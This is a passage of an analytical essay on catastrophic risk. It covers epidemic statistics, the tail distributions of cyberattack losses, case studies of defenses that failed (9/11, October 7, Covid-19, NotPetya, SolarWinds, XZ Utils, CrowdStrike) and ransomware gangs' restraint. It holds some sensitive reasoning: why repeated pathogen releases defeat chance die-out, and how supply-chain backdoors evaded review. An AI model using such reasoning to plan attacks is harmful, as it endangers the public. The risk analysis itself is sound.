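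Medical treatments help most against diseases that doctors already know, which cause most ordinary outbreaks. Fast travel adds most to the danger from a new virus, which can spread before anyone has a vaccine. Deaths from typical epidemics could therefore keep falling while the risk of a very large one stays the same or rises. The available data are too sparse to show whether this is happening.

### Deliberate release

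Natural epidemics show how many people a contagious disease can kill without anyone trying to make it worse. They provide very little evidence about how often someone will start one on purpose, because that depends on what people want and are able to do. Madhav and colleagues leave bioterrorism out of their simulations because including it would require modeling the capabilities and strategies of terrorist organizations.

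The sizes of natural epidemics may also be a poor guide to the size of a deliberate one, because an attacker can choose the pathogen. The deadliest epidemic on Cirillo and Taleb's list killed 1,800 times as many people as the median one. But an attacker couldn't count on matching that toll just by choosing the same disease, plague, which killed only about 3,000 people in Malta in 1592 and 1593. Much of the difference between epidemics therefore comes from the circumstances rather than the pathogen.

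Attackers can choose some of the circumstances too, including where an outbreak starts and how many times they try. Many natural outbreaks die out by luck while still small. If each release had a 50 percent chance of dying out this way, the chance of ten independent releases all doing so would be about 1 in 1,000. Several outbreaks at once would also leave fewer unaffected places that could send help. But an attacker has to obtain a pathogen, keep it alive and release it without getting caught, and natural epidemics provide no evidence about how often people fail at these steps.

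A deliberate epidemic could also be worse than the worst natural one. The Black Death spread at the speed of medieval travel, taking about 22 years, and came from a single natural pathogen. An attacker could release several pathogens at once, or one that doesn't occur in nature, such as a virus designed with the help of AI.

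## Statistics of cyberattack losses

One database of cyberattacks and other computer failures lists more than 130,000 incidents, compared with the 72 epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's record. Cyber incidents rarely kill anyone, so researchers measure the damage in stolen records, money or hours of work. The tail exponents they report range from below 0.4, an extremely heavy tail, to about 1.5.

### Stolen records

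*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied 956 incidents between 2000 and November 2008 in which organizations, mostly American, lost control of people's personal details. The largest was a hack of the retailer TJX that probably exposed more than 90 million identities. The number of identities exposed per incident followed a power law above about 70,000, with $a = 0.7 \pm 0.1$. The number of incidents grew explosively until July 2006 and then leveled off, but the distribution of sizes stayed the same. It was also about the same for companies, schools, government agencies and medical institutions.

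With an exponent $a$ below 1, the total damage grows faster than the number of incidents, because a longer record usually contains a larger worst case. Maillart and Sornette calculate that the total grows as $t^{1/a}$ over time $t$. At a constant rate of incidents, a record twice as long would contain about 2.7 times as many stolen identities. The internet would seem to be getting more dangerous even if the attacks had not changed.

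They also found that the largest losses grew somewhat faster than the number of people an organization employed. They combined this with the known distribution of organization sizes and inferred that an attacker who has already broken in needs hardly more effort to take many identities than to take a few. This is the case in the earlier model of multi-step attacks where the risk of getting caught does not thin the tail. The inference is rough because it comes from subtracting one estimate from another, each uncertain by about 0.1.

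Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, combined two databases and analyzed the 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. These were about 7 percent of all the incidents but contained about 99 percent of the stolen records. The yearly number of large breaches hardly changed, while the exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. These exponents aren't directly comparable with 0.7, because they come from a power law that stops at a maximum size. The maximum accounts for the scarcity of enormous breaches, so a smaller exponent can fit the same data. The analysis excludes incidents of unknown size, which were more than a third of the total.

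The maximum also makes the mean finite. Wheatley and colleagues estimated the maximum at about 200 million records in 2015 and expected it to grow by half within five years. The evidence that a maximum existed looked very strong, with a p-value of about one in ten million. But *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) describes a 2013 breach at Yahoo that involved nearly 3 billion accounts, more than all 619 breaches in the earlier data combined. The breach happened during the period that Wheatley and colleagues studied, but their data didn't include it because Yahoo hadn't yet disclosed it.

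With the 2015 exponent, increasing the maximum breach size from 224 million to 3 billion records raises the average size of a large breach from about 6 million records to about 32 million. The median stays at about 300,000.

### Money lost by companies

*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang et al., 2022) found no clear relationship between the number of records exposed in a breach and its cost. The paper used data from Advisen, a company that supplies information to insurers. Of 132,126 incidents from 2008 to 2020, only 4,667 had a known financial loss. The median loss was $108,000, and the mean was $16.8 million, higher than over 90 percent of the individual losses. The largest 0.5 percent, about 23 incidents, cost roughly as much as all the others combined.

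Eling and colleagues used the Advisen data, the software company SAS's list of corporate losses above $100,000, and the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's list of data breaches. They first corrected for late reporting. Incidents entered the Advisen database an average of 836 days after someone noticed them, so the data always show fewer incidents in the most recent years than actually occurred. After the correction, the number of malicious incidents grew exponentially for two decades. The overall distribution of losses per incident showed no significant shift toward greater severity.

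For financial losses from malicious incidents, the preferred estimates of $a$ were 0.90 in the Advisen data and 0.97 in the SAS data. Values below 1 imply an infinite mean, but the 95 percent intervals run from about 0.63 to 1.17 and from 0.64 to 1.29, so the mean could be finite.

The worst loss gets bigger as attacks become more frequent, even if the distribution of losses stays the same. Under a power law with tail exponent $a$, the largest of $n$ losses grows roughly as $n^{1/a}$. If $a$ is 0.9, ten times as many attacks would make the largest loss about 13 times as big.

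It is less clear whether the tail itself has changed. Eling and colleagues write in their introduction that the tail for malicious incidents has become heavier, but in their detailed results, the tail of financial losses from these incidents was stable or slightly lighter in later years. The clearest move toward a heavier tail was in the number of records exposed through negligence, such as system errors and accidental disclosures. They suggest that an attacker usually wants particular data, while an internal mistake can expose all of a company's data. Very large losses are not always a sign that attackers have the advantage, since some involve no attacker.

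### Studies with milder results

Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analyzed cybercrime complaints made to the Gendarmerie, which polices rural and suburban France. The complaints filed between July 2015 and April 2019 included 60,985 with a stated financial loss. The median loss was €522 and the largest was about €8.1 million. For losses above about €10,000, they estimated a tail exponent of 1.24, which implies an infinite variance but a finite mean, which they consider necessary for insuring the risk.

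A second estimator gave an exponent of 1.04, with an interval extending below 1, so these data don't rule out an infinite mean either. The complaints also came mostly from individuals, and most were about fraud. A fraudster can take only what a victim has or can borrow, so this sample could hardly have included a billion-euro loss.

*Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (Kuypers and Maillart, 2018) uses the internal records of one large American organization, whose staff logged 60,767 security incidents between November 2008 and January 2015 and the hours they spent on each. The 100 largest incidents took 25 percent of the total time. The tail exponent was about 1.5 overall and generally rose over the six years, so the incidents became less extreme. Some periods still had outliers beyond the fitted curve. In one six-month period, a single incident took 2,762 of the 11,774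 hours.

The extreme lost-laptop cases disappeared from the tail after the organization began encrypting entire disks. Investigating a missing laptop with sensitive files could take an enormous amount of work, and such cases had accounted for 45 percent of the time spent on lost devices. Encryption keeps a thief from reading the files, and most American states don't require a company to notify people about the loss of fully encrypted data. It therefore caps the harm from a lost laptop rather than blocking the loss itself. As expected, the exponent for the remaining incidents hardly changed, going from 1.89 to 1.85.

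The improvement in the organization as a whole is harder to interpret. In late 2012, new rules required staff to log every incident, however small. This would have made large incidents a smaller share of the record even if they were as common as before. The change affects Kuypers and Maillart's exponents less because they come from the larger incidents only.

Researchers who studied data breaches in roughly the same years also disagree about the trend. Eling and colleagues cite *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016), which found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches between 2005 and 2015, contradicting Wheatley and colleagues' finding of an increasingly heavy tail. Eling and colleagues also mention a 2021 study by Woods and co-authors in which the best fit was a gamma distribution, which is skewed but not heavy-tailed. Eling and colleagues attribute the conflicting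 results largely to differences in data and methods.

### Different limits for different kinds of damage

Much of the disagreement disappears when the estimates are sorted by what they measure.

| Damage measured | Incidents with a known size | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| Records in large breaches, 2015 estimate | 619 (2007–2015) | 0.37, with a maximum size |
| Records in malicious breaches, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse | 2,011 | 0.43 |
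| Identities lost, 2000–2008 | 956 | 0.7 |
| Accounts affected by malicious incidents, Advisen | 38,985 | 0.82 |
| Financial losses from malicious incidents, Advisen | 2,476 | 0.90 |
| Financial losses from malicious incidents, SAS | 1,451 | 0.97 |
| Financial losses in French complaints | 60,985 | 1.24 |
| Staff hours in one organization | 60,767 | 1.5 |

The number of stolen records has the heaviest-tailed distribution, followed by financial losses and then the hours security teams spend responding. An attacker can copy 100 million records almost as easily as 100,000, and the only firm limit is the number of records that exist. A company's owners usually can't lose more than the company is worth, and a security team has a limited number of working hours.

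The tail exponents for records and money would differ even if every stolen record led to some financial loss. If the cost of a breach grows as the number of records raised to a power $\beta$, the exponent for money is $a/\beta$, where $a$ is the exponent for records. For example, if a breach of ten times as many records costs five times as much, $\beta$ is about 0.7, and an exponent of 0.6 for records becomes 0.86 for money. Shevchenko and colleagues found that real costs follow no such neat rule, but the example shows how a very heavy tail for records can go with a milder one for money.

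The limit on losses across a whole economy also depends on how many victims a single attack can hit at once. Databases that list victims separately may not show the combined loss at all. If a shared failure cost 100,000 companies $1 million each, each loss would look unremarkable, but the total would be $100 billion.

### The costliest cyber events since 1998

Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, tried to measure these economy-wide losses. He found 24 events between 1998 and 2024 that had a significant number of victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion, with a mean of $14.8 billion and a median of about $5 billion.

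The individual figures are weak. Johansmeyer collected 93 published estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular articles listing the worst computer viruses in history. Ten events had only one estimate or several identical ones, which could all have come from the same original source. Where estimates conflicted, he chose according to how credible each source seemed. The only source for a 1998 virus called Chernobyl gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". He settled on $1 billion, which he concedes could fairly be called guesswork.

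The next table lists the five costliest events, all of them worms that spread by email, and the costliest since 2009.

| Event | Year | Published estimates | Figure chosen | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $30–37.1 billion | $37 billion | $73 billion |
| MyDoom | 2004 | $4–38.5 billion | $38 billion | $72.8 billion |
| Klez | 2001 | $9–19.8 billion | $18.9 billion | $39.6 billion |
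| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $7.7–15 billion | $15 billion | $32.3 billion |
| Yaha | 2003 | $11.1 billion | $11.1 billion | $21.7 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | $3–57 billion | $10 billion | $13 billion |

For the top three, which make up about half of the total, Johansmeyer relied partly on estimates from mi2g, a security firm that other experts accused of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. He makes the strange argument that this criticism is perhaps the best sign of the firm's credibility.

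For MOVEit, a 2023 data theft that affected many organizations, he rejected published estimates of $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion. They came from multiplying the number of stolen records by $165, a standard cost per record. By that method, one victim with 1.2 million exposed records would have lost $198 million, about twice what NotPetya had cost the same company. Insurers told him the whole event cost less than $1 billion, so he used $1 billion.

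Johansmeyer concludes that major cyber events have become much less costly. The years from 1998 to 2004 account for 82 percent of the losses, and no event since 2009 has reached the average of $14.8 billion. But the early figures are the least reliable, and if mi2g exaggerated them, much of the decline could be an artifact.

He also concludes that economies can absorb losses of this size. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone, almost as much as all 24 cyber events cost over 27 years. If the estimates of cyber losses are exaggerated, this argument is stronger, because the true losses are smaller.

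The comparison leaves out a lot of cyber damage because it sets 24 large events against a full year of natural disasters of every size. Johansmeyer's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026) gives the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax and a 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover as examples of big losses that don't count because they had a single main victim. The comparison also omits ordinary cybercrime. Eling and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that cybercrime costs the world $1 trillion a year. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, ordinary cybercrime would cost about seven times as much per year as the 24 events did. This evidence suggests that typical attacks have caused most of the cost of cyberattacks so far.

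The 24 losses still look heavy-tailed. A power law fitted to them has an exponent of about 0.5, plus or minus 0.1. If that power law had no upper limit, 24 events would have about a 93 percent chance of including a loss above $73 billion, but none exceeded that amount. This is a weak sign that something limits the largest losses, perhaps partly that victims can often restore their systems. With so few events and such poor estimates, the absence of a larger loss could also be luck.

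### What 25 years without a catastrophe can rule out

Johansmeyer points out that in 25 years there has been no cyberattack that changed the world or even one society. How much this says about the future depends on how often such attacks could have been due and still not have happened. If they occur at random at a constant rate of $r$ per year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-rT}$. That chance falls to 5 percent when $rT$ is about 3, which gives an upper bound on the rate at 95 percent confidence:

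$$r \le \frac{3}{T}$$

With 25 years free of catastrophic attacks, the upper bound on their annual rate is 0.12, or about one every eight years. Higher rates are hard to reconcile with the record, but many lower rates that would still be worrying are consistent with it.

| Rate per year | Chance of 25 quiet years | Chance of at least one in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 99% |
| 0.12 | 5% | 95% |
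| 0.05 | 29% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 2.5% |

The record is strong evidence against a rate of one society-changing cyberattack every few years. It barely helps to distinguish an annual rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, because a quarter-century without such an attack was likely at either rate. Lowering the upper bound on the annual rate to 1 in 100 would take 300 years without one.

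The sizes of past losses suggest a rate lower than the bound. Extending the power law fitted to Johansmeyer's 24 events gives about a 0.8 percent chance per year of a loss above $10 trillion, which is roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. The chance falls to 0.1 percent if the exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.5, and to zero if damage cannot exceed some limit below $10 trillion. These figures are mostly extrapolation, because the largest of the 24 losses was less than a hundredth of $10 trillion. For comparison, the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion.

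The bound also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful. Much less of the economy would have stopped in 2001 if its computers had failed, so the early years are weak evidence about the present rate. If conditions have resembled today's for only the last ten years, the bound is 0.3 per year.

Growth in the number of attacks weakens the bound further. Suppose that every attack has the same tiny chance of becoming a catastrophe and that the number of attacks per year doubles every three years. The 25-year record then contains only as many attacks as 4.3 years at today's pace, so the bound on today's rate of catastrophes becomes 3/4.3, or about 0.7 per year. A new technology that made catastrophic attacks much easier would restart the count of years without a catastrophe. After two such years, the bound would be 1.5 per year, which is too high to rule out much.

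## Disasters that got past defenses that usually worked

By the summer of 2001, nobody had hijacked or bombed an American airliner in more than ten years. The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* reports that many people in aviation security took this as confirmation that their system was working, and that one official testified that the agency thought it had won the battle against hijacking. By the bound used above for cyberattacks, ten years without a hijacking are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 a year. They were also very weak evidence about a kind of hijacking that nobody had tried.

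The other defenses in this section also had good records before they failed. For each one, the useful questions are how well it had worked, how the threat got around it, why the damage grew so large, and what limited it.

### Aviation security before September 11

American flights had seven layers of protection, from intelligence to security on board. Officials worried mostly about bombs, because explosives on aircraft had killed many people and hijackings had not.

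On September 11, a computer program that flagged potentially dangerous passengers selected nine of the 19 hijackers. But the airlines only had to scan these passengers' checked bags for explosives or hold the bags until their owners had boarded, which makes sense against a bomber who plans to stay off the plane. Several of the nine had checked no bags, so being selected had no effect on them. Before 1998, selected passengers had been searched more thoroughly. Officials limited the extra screening to checked bags in large part because they thought the checkpoints were working.

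On September 11, 2001, airport checkpoints allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches. Flight crews were trained to delay, land the plane and give in to hijackers if necessary, because earlier hijackers had wanted to bargain and longer hijackings were more likely to end peacefully. The 9/11 Commission's *The Four Flights* concludes that this strategy "offered no defense" against hijackers who meant to crash the plane. The layers of defense relied on the same assumption about what attackers wanted, so in practice the hijackers only had to get past the checkpoint.

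In August 1999, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paper listed a suicide hijacking among its scenarios, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight*. The analysts judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate for the release of prisoners. Between April and September 2001, the FAA received at least 52 warnings and intelligence items about al-Qaeda, but none was detailed enough to prompt specific precautions, according to JURIST's *Declassified report on aviation security* (2005).

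The same chapter quotes a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center who, a few months before the attacks, argued against redefining counterterrorism around catastrophic attacks. He wrote that smaller attacks would account for the greater part of the terrorism Americans could expect, and of its costs. He was right that most attacks would not be catastrophic, but badly wrong about the costs.

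The damage was so large because the same method worked on four flights, all heavily fueled to cross the country. NIST, the federal agency that investigated the collapse of the World Trade Center, estimates that about 17,400 people were in the two towers and that about 2,150 of them died. If each tower had held its full 19,800 occupants, about 14,000 people could not have escaped.

Air defense did little to stop the 9/11 attack. The military had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacked plane and none of the other three. Air traffic managers halted takeoffs nationwide and then ordered every aircraft to land, and the 9/11 Commission reports that about 4,500 soon did. Passengers on the fourth plane heard about the other crashes and fought back, and the plane crashed 125 miles from Washington, 77 minutes after the first impact. The attack had relied on people expecting a traditional hijacking,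 and it stopped working once they no longer did.

### The border around Gaza

Israel's defenses around Gaza seemed to be working well before October 7, 2023. The German broadcaster DW reports that after a short war in 2021, the Israeli military said its underground barrier had reduced infiltration to a minimum. The military's inquiry later found that the barrier had created a false sense of security, which led to fewer troops at the border.

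The regional command had planned for, at worst, about 70 attackers crossing in two places, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, but about 5,000 came. They faced fewer than 700 soldiers, according to All Israel News. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* reports that they broke through the fence in 114 places under cover of thousands of rockets.

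Michigan Public (2025) reports that Israel's domestic intelligence agency, Shin Bet, learned of a version of the plan as early as 2018 but did not consider it a realistic threat. Military intelligence obtained a plan in 2022 and also dismissed it as unrealistic. That July, a senior officer ordered preparations for a war based on it, but nobody acted on the order. The head of the military first heard of the plan two weeks after the war began.

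The attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, partly because they quickly overran the division that was supposed to contain a breach. The division's defeat disrupted the chain of command, so headquarters had no accurate picture of the attack and responded slowly, according to FDD (2025), a Washington research institute. BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians* reports that Israeli forces took hours to regain control of the border area and days to clear it. No barrier or local reserve contained the attack, which ended when reinforcements arrived.

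The evidence about October 7 is less reliable than the evidence about September 11 because the Israeli agencies investigated themselves. One military inquiry found that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, although the military acknowledged at least ten warning signs in the previous two years. Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* reports that a later panel, led by a retired general, concluded that the surprise had not come from a lack of information. Shin Bet partly blamed government policy. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry three years after the attack. In June 2026, the High Court told the state comptroller to stop four audits, including one on the defense of the Gaza border, according to the Israeli news site Walla (2026).

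### Covid-19 after SARS

Health workers stopped SARS in 2003 without a vaccine or an effective drug. They isolated the sick, traced their contacts and quarantined those who might be infected. The outbreak ended within months, after about 8,100 known cases and 774 deaths.

The method worked because people with SARS rarely infected others before they had symptoms. Isolating every patient at the first symptom prevents all infections except the share $\theta$ that happens before symptoms start or without symptoms. That cuts $R$, the number of people each patient infects, to $R\theta$, which has to be below 1 to end the outbreak. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, estimated that $\theta$ was below 11 percent for SARS. With $R = 3$, perfect isolation would have cut new infections per patient to about 0.3 or less.

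Covid-19 spread much earlier in the illness. *Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* (He, Lau and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 44 percent of infections in the cases it studied happened before the infecting patient had symptoms. With the same $R$, perfect isolation at the first symptom would have left about 1.3 new infections per patient, so the epidemic would still have grown. A related virus with different timing could get past the defense without anyone planning a way around it.

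Quarantining contacts before they fell ill could make up some of the difference, and a few places held the virus off for a long time by combining this with strict border controls. Most governments reacted too late to try. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020, when it knew of about 100 cases outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response at the WHO's request, called February 2020 a lost month because so many countries waited to see what would happen. By then, the virus was spreading in many countries. Changes in behavior slowed it, and immunity from vaccines and infections eventually made it much less deadly.

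### Trusted software updates

Installing updates promptly is standard security advice, and nearly every update is harmless. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence used updates to a Ukrainian tax program to distribute the destructive malware NotPetya. Customers' computers accepted the updates because they came from the program's real maker.

NotPetya then spread in two ways. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier and that another worm, WannaCry, had used in May. It also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, including patched ones, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole company. Because multinationals had connected their Ukrainian offices to their networks elsewhere, the damage spread far beyond the intended target.

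NotPetya stopped spreading mainly because it moved through connected networks and didn't search the whole internet for victims. Johansmeyer considers it overrated, since the stock market did not react and the best-known victims moved on fairly quickly. That is a reasonable point about the world economy, but it doesn't mean the defense worked, because the malware had already wiped computers, which the victims then had to restore.

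In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service used the same kind of channel for spying. It broke into the system SolarWinds used to build its network management program, Orion, and added a backdoor to updates that went out from March onward. SolarWinds signed these updates digitally, which proved that they came from the company but not that they were safe. The malicious code also waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators, which made its activity hard to trace to the update.

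Up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised Orion update. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in which the spies had gone further, or roughly 0.6 percent of 18,000. The harm was limited largely by the spies' aims, and they could have done far more damage if they had wanted to destroy data. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed suspicious traffic from an Orion server in May 2020, but investigators did not work out the cause. The operation continued until December, when the security company FireEye found that it had been hacked and traced the intrusion to the update.

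The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 did not get as far. XZ Utils is a free data compression program included in most versions of Linux, and a volunteer had maintained it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for about two years, while other accounts pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many of the world's servers. Part of the malicious code was only in the packaged release, not in the public source code, where other programmers would have been more likely to see it.

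Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March while testing the speed of a database. He noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and investigated. The backdoor had reached several test versions of Linux but not the stable versions that most servers use.

Freund's discovery was lucky, but he had time to make it because Linux distributors test new software before adding it to stable versions. Others might have found the backdoor later, since it was already causing errors in automated tests. Nobody knows how long that would have taken or how many servers would have been exposed by then. A backdoor that didn't slow anything down might have gone unnoticed for years.

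### When the protection is what fails

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's software runs in the core of the operating system so that it can stop malware early, and an error there can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's own analysis found that the computers crashed because the update used 21 pieces of information and the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier updates of the same type had worked since March because none had needed the 21st. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. The damage was limited because the crash destroyed no data and affected fewer than 1 percent of Windows computers. Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, gives one cost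 estimate of $5.4 billion and another of $1 billion to $3 billion, and finds the lower one more realistic, partly because of what insurers told him.

If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of the computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since started releasing updates in stages. Staged releases are an inexpensive way to limit damage, but they work only for failures that people notice quickly. They would not have helped much against the SolarWinds update, which sat on customers' networks for months with no visible effect.

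In November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communication failed. The agency had presumably kept its systems running through many earlier repairs, though it has not published how many. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to repairs made after an urgent alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. He said some systems did "not come back up" as expected, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The NSA, however, described the work as scheduled routine maintenance.

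The disruption to the NSA's internal network lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). It affected so many people because they all depended on the same network. The agency kept its most important capabilities running and brought staff back in staggered shifts, because logins put the most strain on the recovering system. Officials said there was no sign of an attack. The Associated Press article reports that AI had helped find the PHP flaws, but Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* reports that it was not known whether a person or an AI had found the flaw involved.

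These failures show that installing updates faster can prevent some disasters but spread others. Many of NotPetya's victims had left a known flaw unpatched for three months, while CrowdStrike's customers received a bad file within minutes. Waiting to install an update gives others time to discover whether it is faulty, but it also gives attackers time to exploit the flaw that a good update fixes. Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using AI to analyze patches and find the flaws they fix, which makes waiting more dangerous.

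### What the failures have in common

| Case | What the defense was prepared for | Trusted channel | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | Bombs in bags and hijackers who bargain | Airport checkpoint | Suicide hijacking considered in 1999 |
| October 7 | Small raids | Border barrier | Attack plan known |
| Covid-19 | Diseases that spread after symptoms start | None | International emergency declared |
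| NotPetya | Malware from unknown sources | One company's updates | WannaCry, six weeks earlier |
| SolarWinds | Forged updates | One company's signed updates | Suspicious traffic in May |
| XZ Utils | Bad code in the public source | One trusted volunteer | Errors in tests |
| CrowdStrike | Faults like those already tested | One company's updates | None known |

The most consistent pattern is that defenders measured success against threats they already knew. Trust in a single channel explains the software failures well but has little to do with Covid-19. The table omits the NSA outage because too little about it is public.

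Success can also weaken a defense. American officials eased the consequences of being flagged in prescreening because they trusted the checkpoints, and Israel reduced its troops because it trusted the barrier. In both cases, good results at blocking attacks made it seem unnecessary to limit the damage from one that got through, so the defenders gave up protection they would need once the main defense failed. The record against typical attacks can therefore improve while the worst case gets worse, even if the attackers don't change.

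Discounted warnings are harder to judge. Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, testified that there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings of terrorist threats before September 11. If 1 in 10,000 was about a real catastrophe, an official who dismissed all of them would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. After an attack, it is easy to see which warning mattered. But the number of false warnings is a poor excuse when a single precaution, such as a strong cockpit door, would have protected against many of the possible plots. Precautions can also cause disasters. In 2015, a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out behind such a door and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

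### What the choice of cases hides

This section includes only cases where something went wrong or nearly did. They show that a good record can precede a disaster, but not how often it does. Suppose 100 defenses all have excellent records, rely on a single channel and ignore most warnings, and five of them fail catastrophically. Someone who studied only those five would find all three features every time. But the 95 that held would have the same features, so the features would not help predict which defense will fail next.

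Some of these defenses may also have been less effective than their records made them look. Government auditors had documented serious weaknesses at airport checkpoints for twenty years, and the decade without a hijacking may have been mostly due to a lack of attempts. Likewise, most software updates are safe because nobody has tampered with them, not because customers' computers would detect tampering. Showing that a defense usually stops typical attacks requires knowing how many it faced, and in several of these cases nobody knows.

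Control of nuclear weapons is the most important example of a defense that has never had such a breach. Since 1945, there has been no accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion, and no terrorist group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon. Eighty-one years without such an event put an upper bound of about 0.037 a year on the rate, or one event in 27 years. Counting weapon-years gives a tighter bound for accidents, because arsenals used to be much larger. Published estimates of the world's stockpiles add up to roughly 2.4 million weapon-years. If each weapon carried the same risk, the bound for today's 12,000 or so weapons would be about 0.015 a year, or one accident in 67 years.

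This is better evidence than aviation security had in 2001, but it is still far from showing that the risk is negligible. The record also includes near misses. In 1961, a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer who reviewed the accident for Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American weapons, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In 2007, the US Air Force flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country by mistake, and nobody noticed for about a day and a half that the warheads were missing from storage.

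Unlike most of the failed defenses, nuclear safety was designed around rare accidents. American standards from 1968 required the chance of a nuclear explosion to be below one in a million even if a weapon was in a crash or a fire. The record may be so good because of this design, because weapons-grade material is hard to make, because governments guard their weapons closely, or because of luck. The record doesn't show how much each of these mattered, and only some of them would apply to weapons that are easier to copy or steal.

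Smallpox is another encouraging example. The last known case was in 1978, when the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a woman who worked in the building. Countries then destroyed or handed over their stocks until only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, were officially allowed to keep the virus. That left fewer laboratories where carelessness could start an epidemic. But in 2014, workers clearing out a storeroom in Maryland found vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and tests showed that the virus in some of them was still alive.

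A list of defenses that have not yet failed is also a biased sample, because a defense drops off the list when it fails. In August 2001, a researcher looking for defenses without a catastrophic breach could reasonably have included American aviation security.

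## What attackers have wanted, and how that has limited damage

The Russian spies behind the SolarWinds operation wanted to read data, so they left their victims' computers running. Many attackers have had similar reasons to do less damage than they could. This restraint gives victims a kind of protection that they didn't build and can't test. It doesn't protect them from attackers who want to cause damage, or from harm that nobody intends. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes unintended AI disasters among its scenarios.

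### Ransoms

Ransomware gangs lock a company's files, or copy them and threaten to publish them, until the company pays. A gang earns nothing from a victim that has gone bankrupt, and little from one that doubts it will get its files back. In 2020, Reuters journalists read the chat in which the travel company CWT negotiated with its attackers. The gang asked for $10 million and settled for $4.5 million after CWT's representative pleaded that the pandemic had hurt the company. The gang also gave CWT some advice on computer security.

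Gangs also try not to provoke governments. In May 2021, the gang DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down a pipeline that carries almost half of the American East Coast's fuel. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. DarkSide said it only wanted money and would check its partners' targets in future, but within a week it said it had lost control of its servers and was closing. The same month, the gang Conti crippled the computers of Ireland's health service, then gave it the decryption tool for free. Conti still threatened to publish patients' records, and the service needed about four months to restore its systems.

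These retreats did not last. A new gang called BlackMatter, which probably included members of DarkSide, appeared that July with a list of targets it said it would not attack, such as hospitals and pipelines. In September it attacked an Iowa farm cooperative, whose negotiator objected that the food supply was critical too. The gang answered that its rules didn't cover the cooperative.

In December 2023, the FBI seized the websites of ALPHV, a gang it had linked to DarkSide, and ALPHV responded by telling its partners that they could attack hospitals. Two months later, one of those partners attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health care system. Its parent company paid a $22 million ransom and estimated that the attack cost it about $3 billion that year. Police pressure probably helped close DarkSide, but it may also have pushed ALPHV to drop its limits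 on targets.

Victims have become much less willing to pay ransoms. The share who paid fell from 78.9 percent in 2022 to 63.8 percent in 2024 and 28.8 percent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Gangs claimed 50 percent more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026), but the research company Chainalysis has traced only about $820 million in payments, roughly the same as the year before. The median payment in the Chainalysis data rose from $12,738 to $59,565 as gangs went after larger victims. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organizations that had been attacked, found however that the median payment fell while the average cost of recovery rose.

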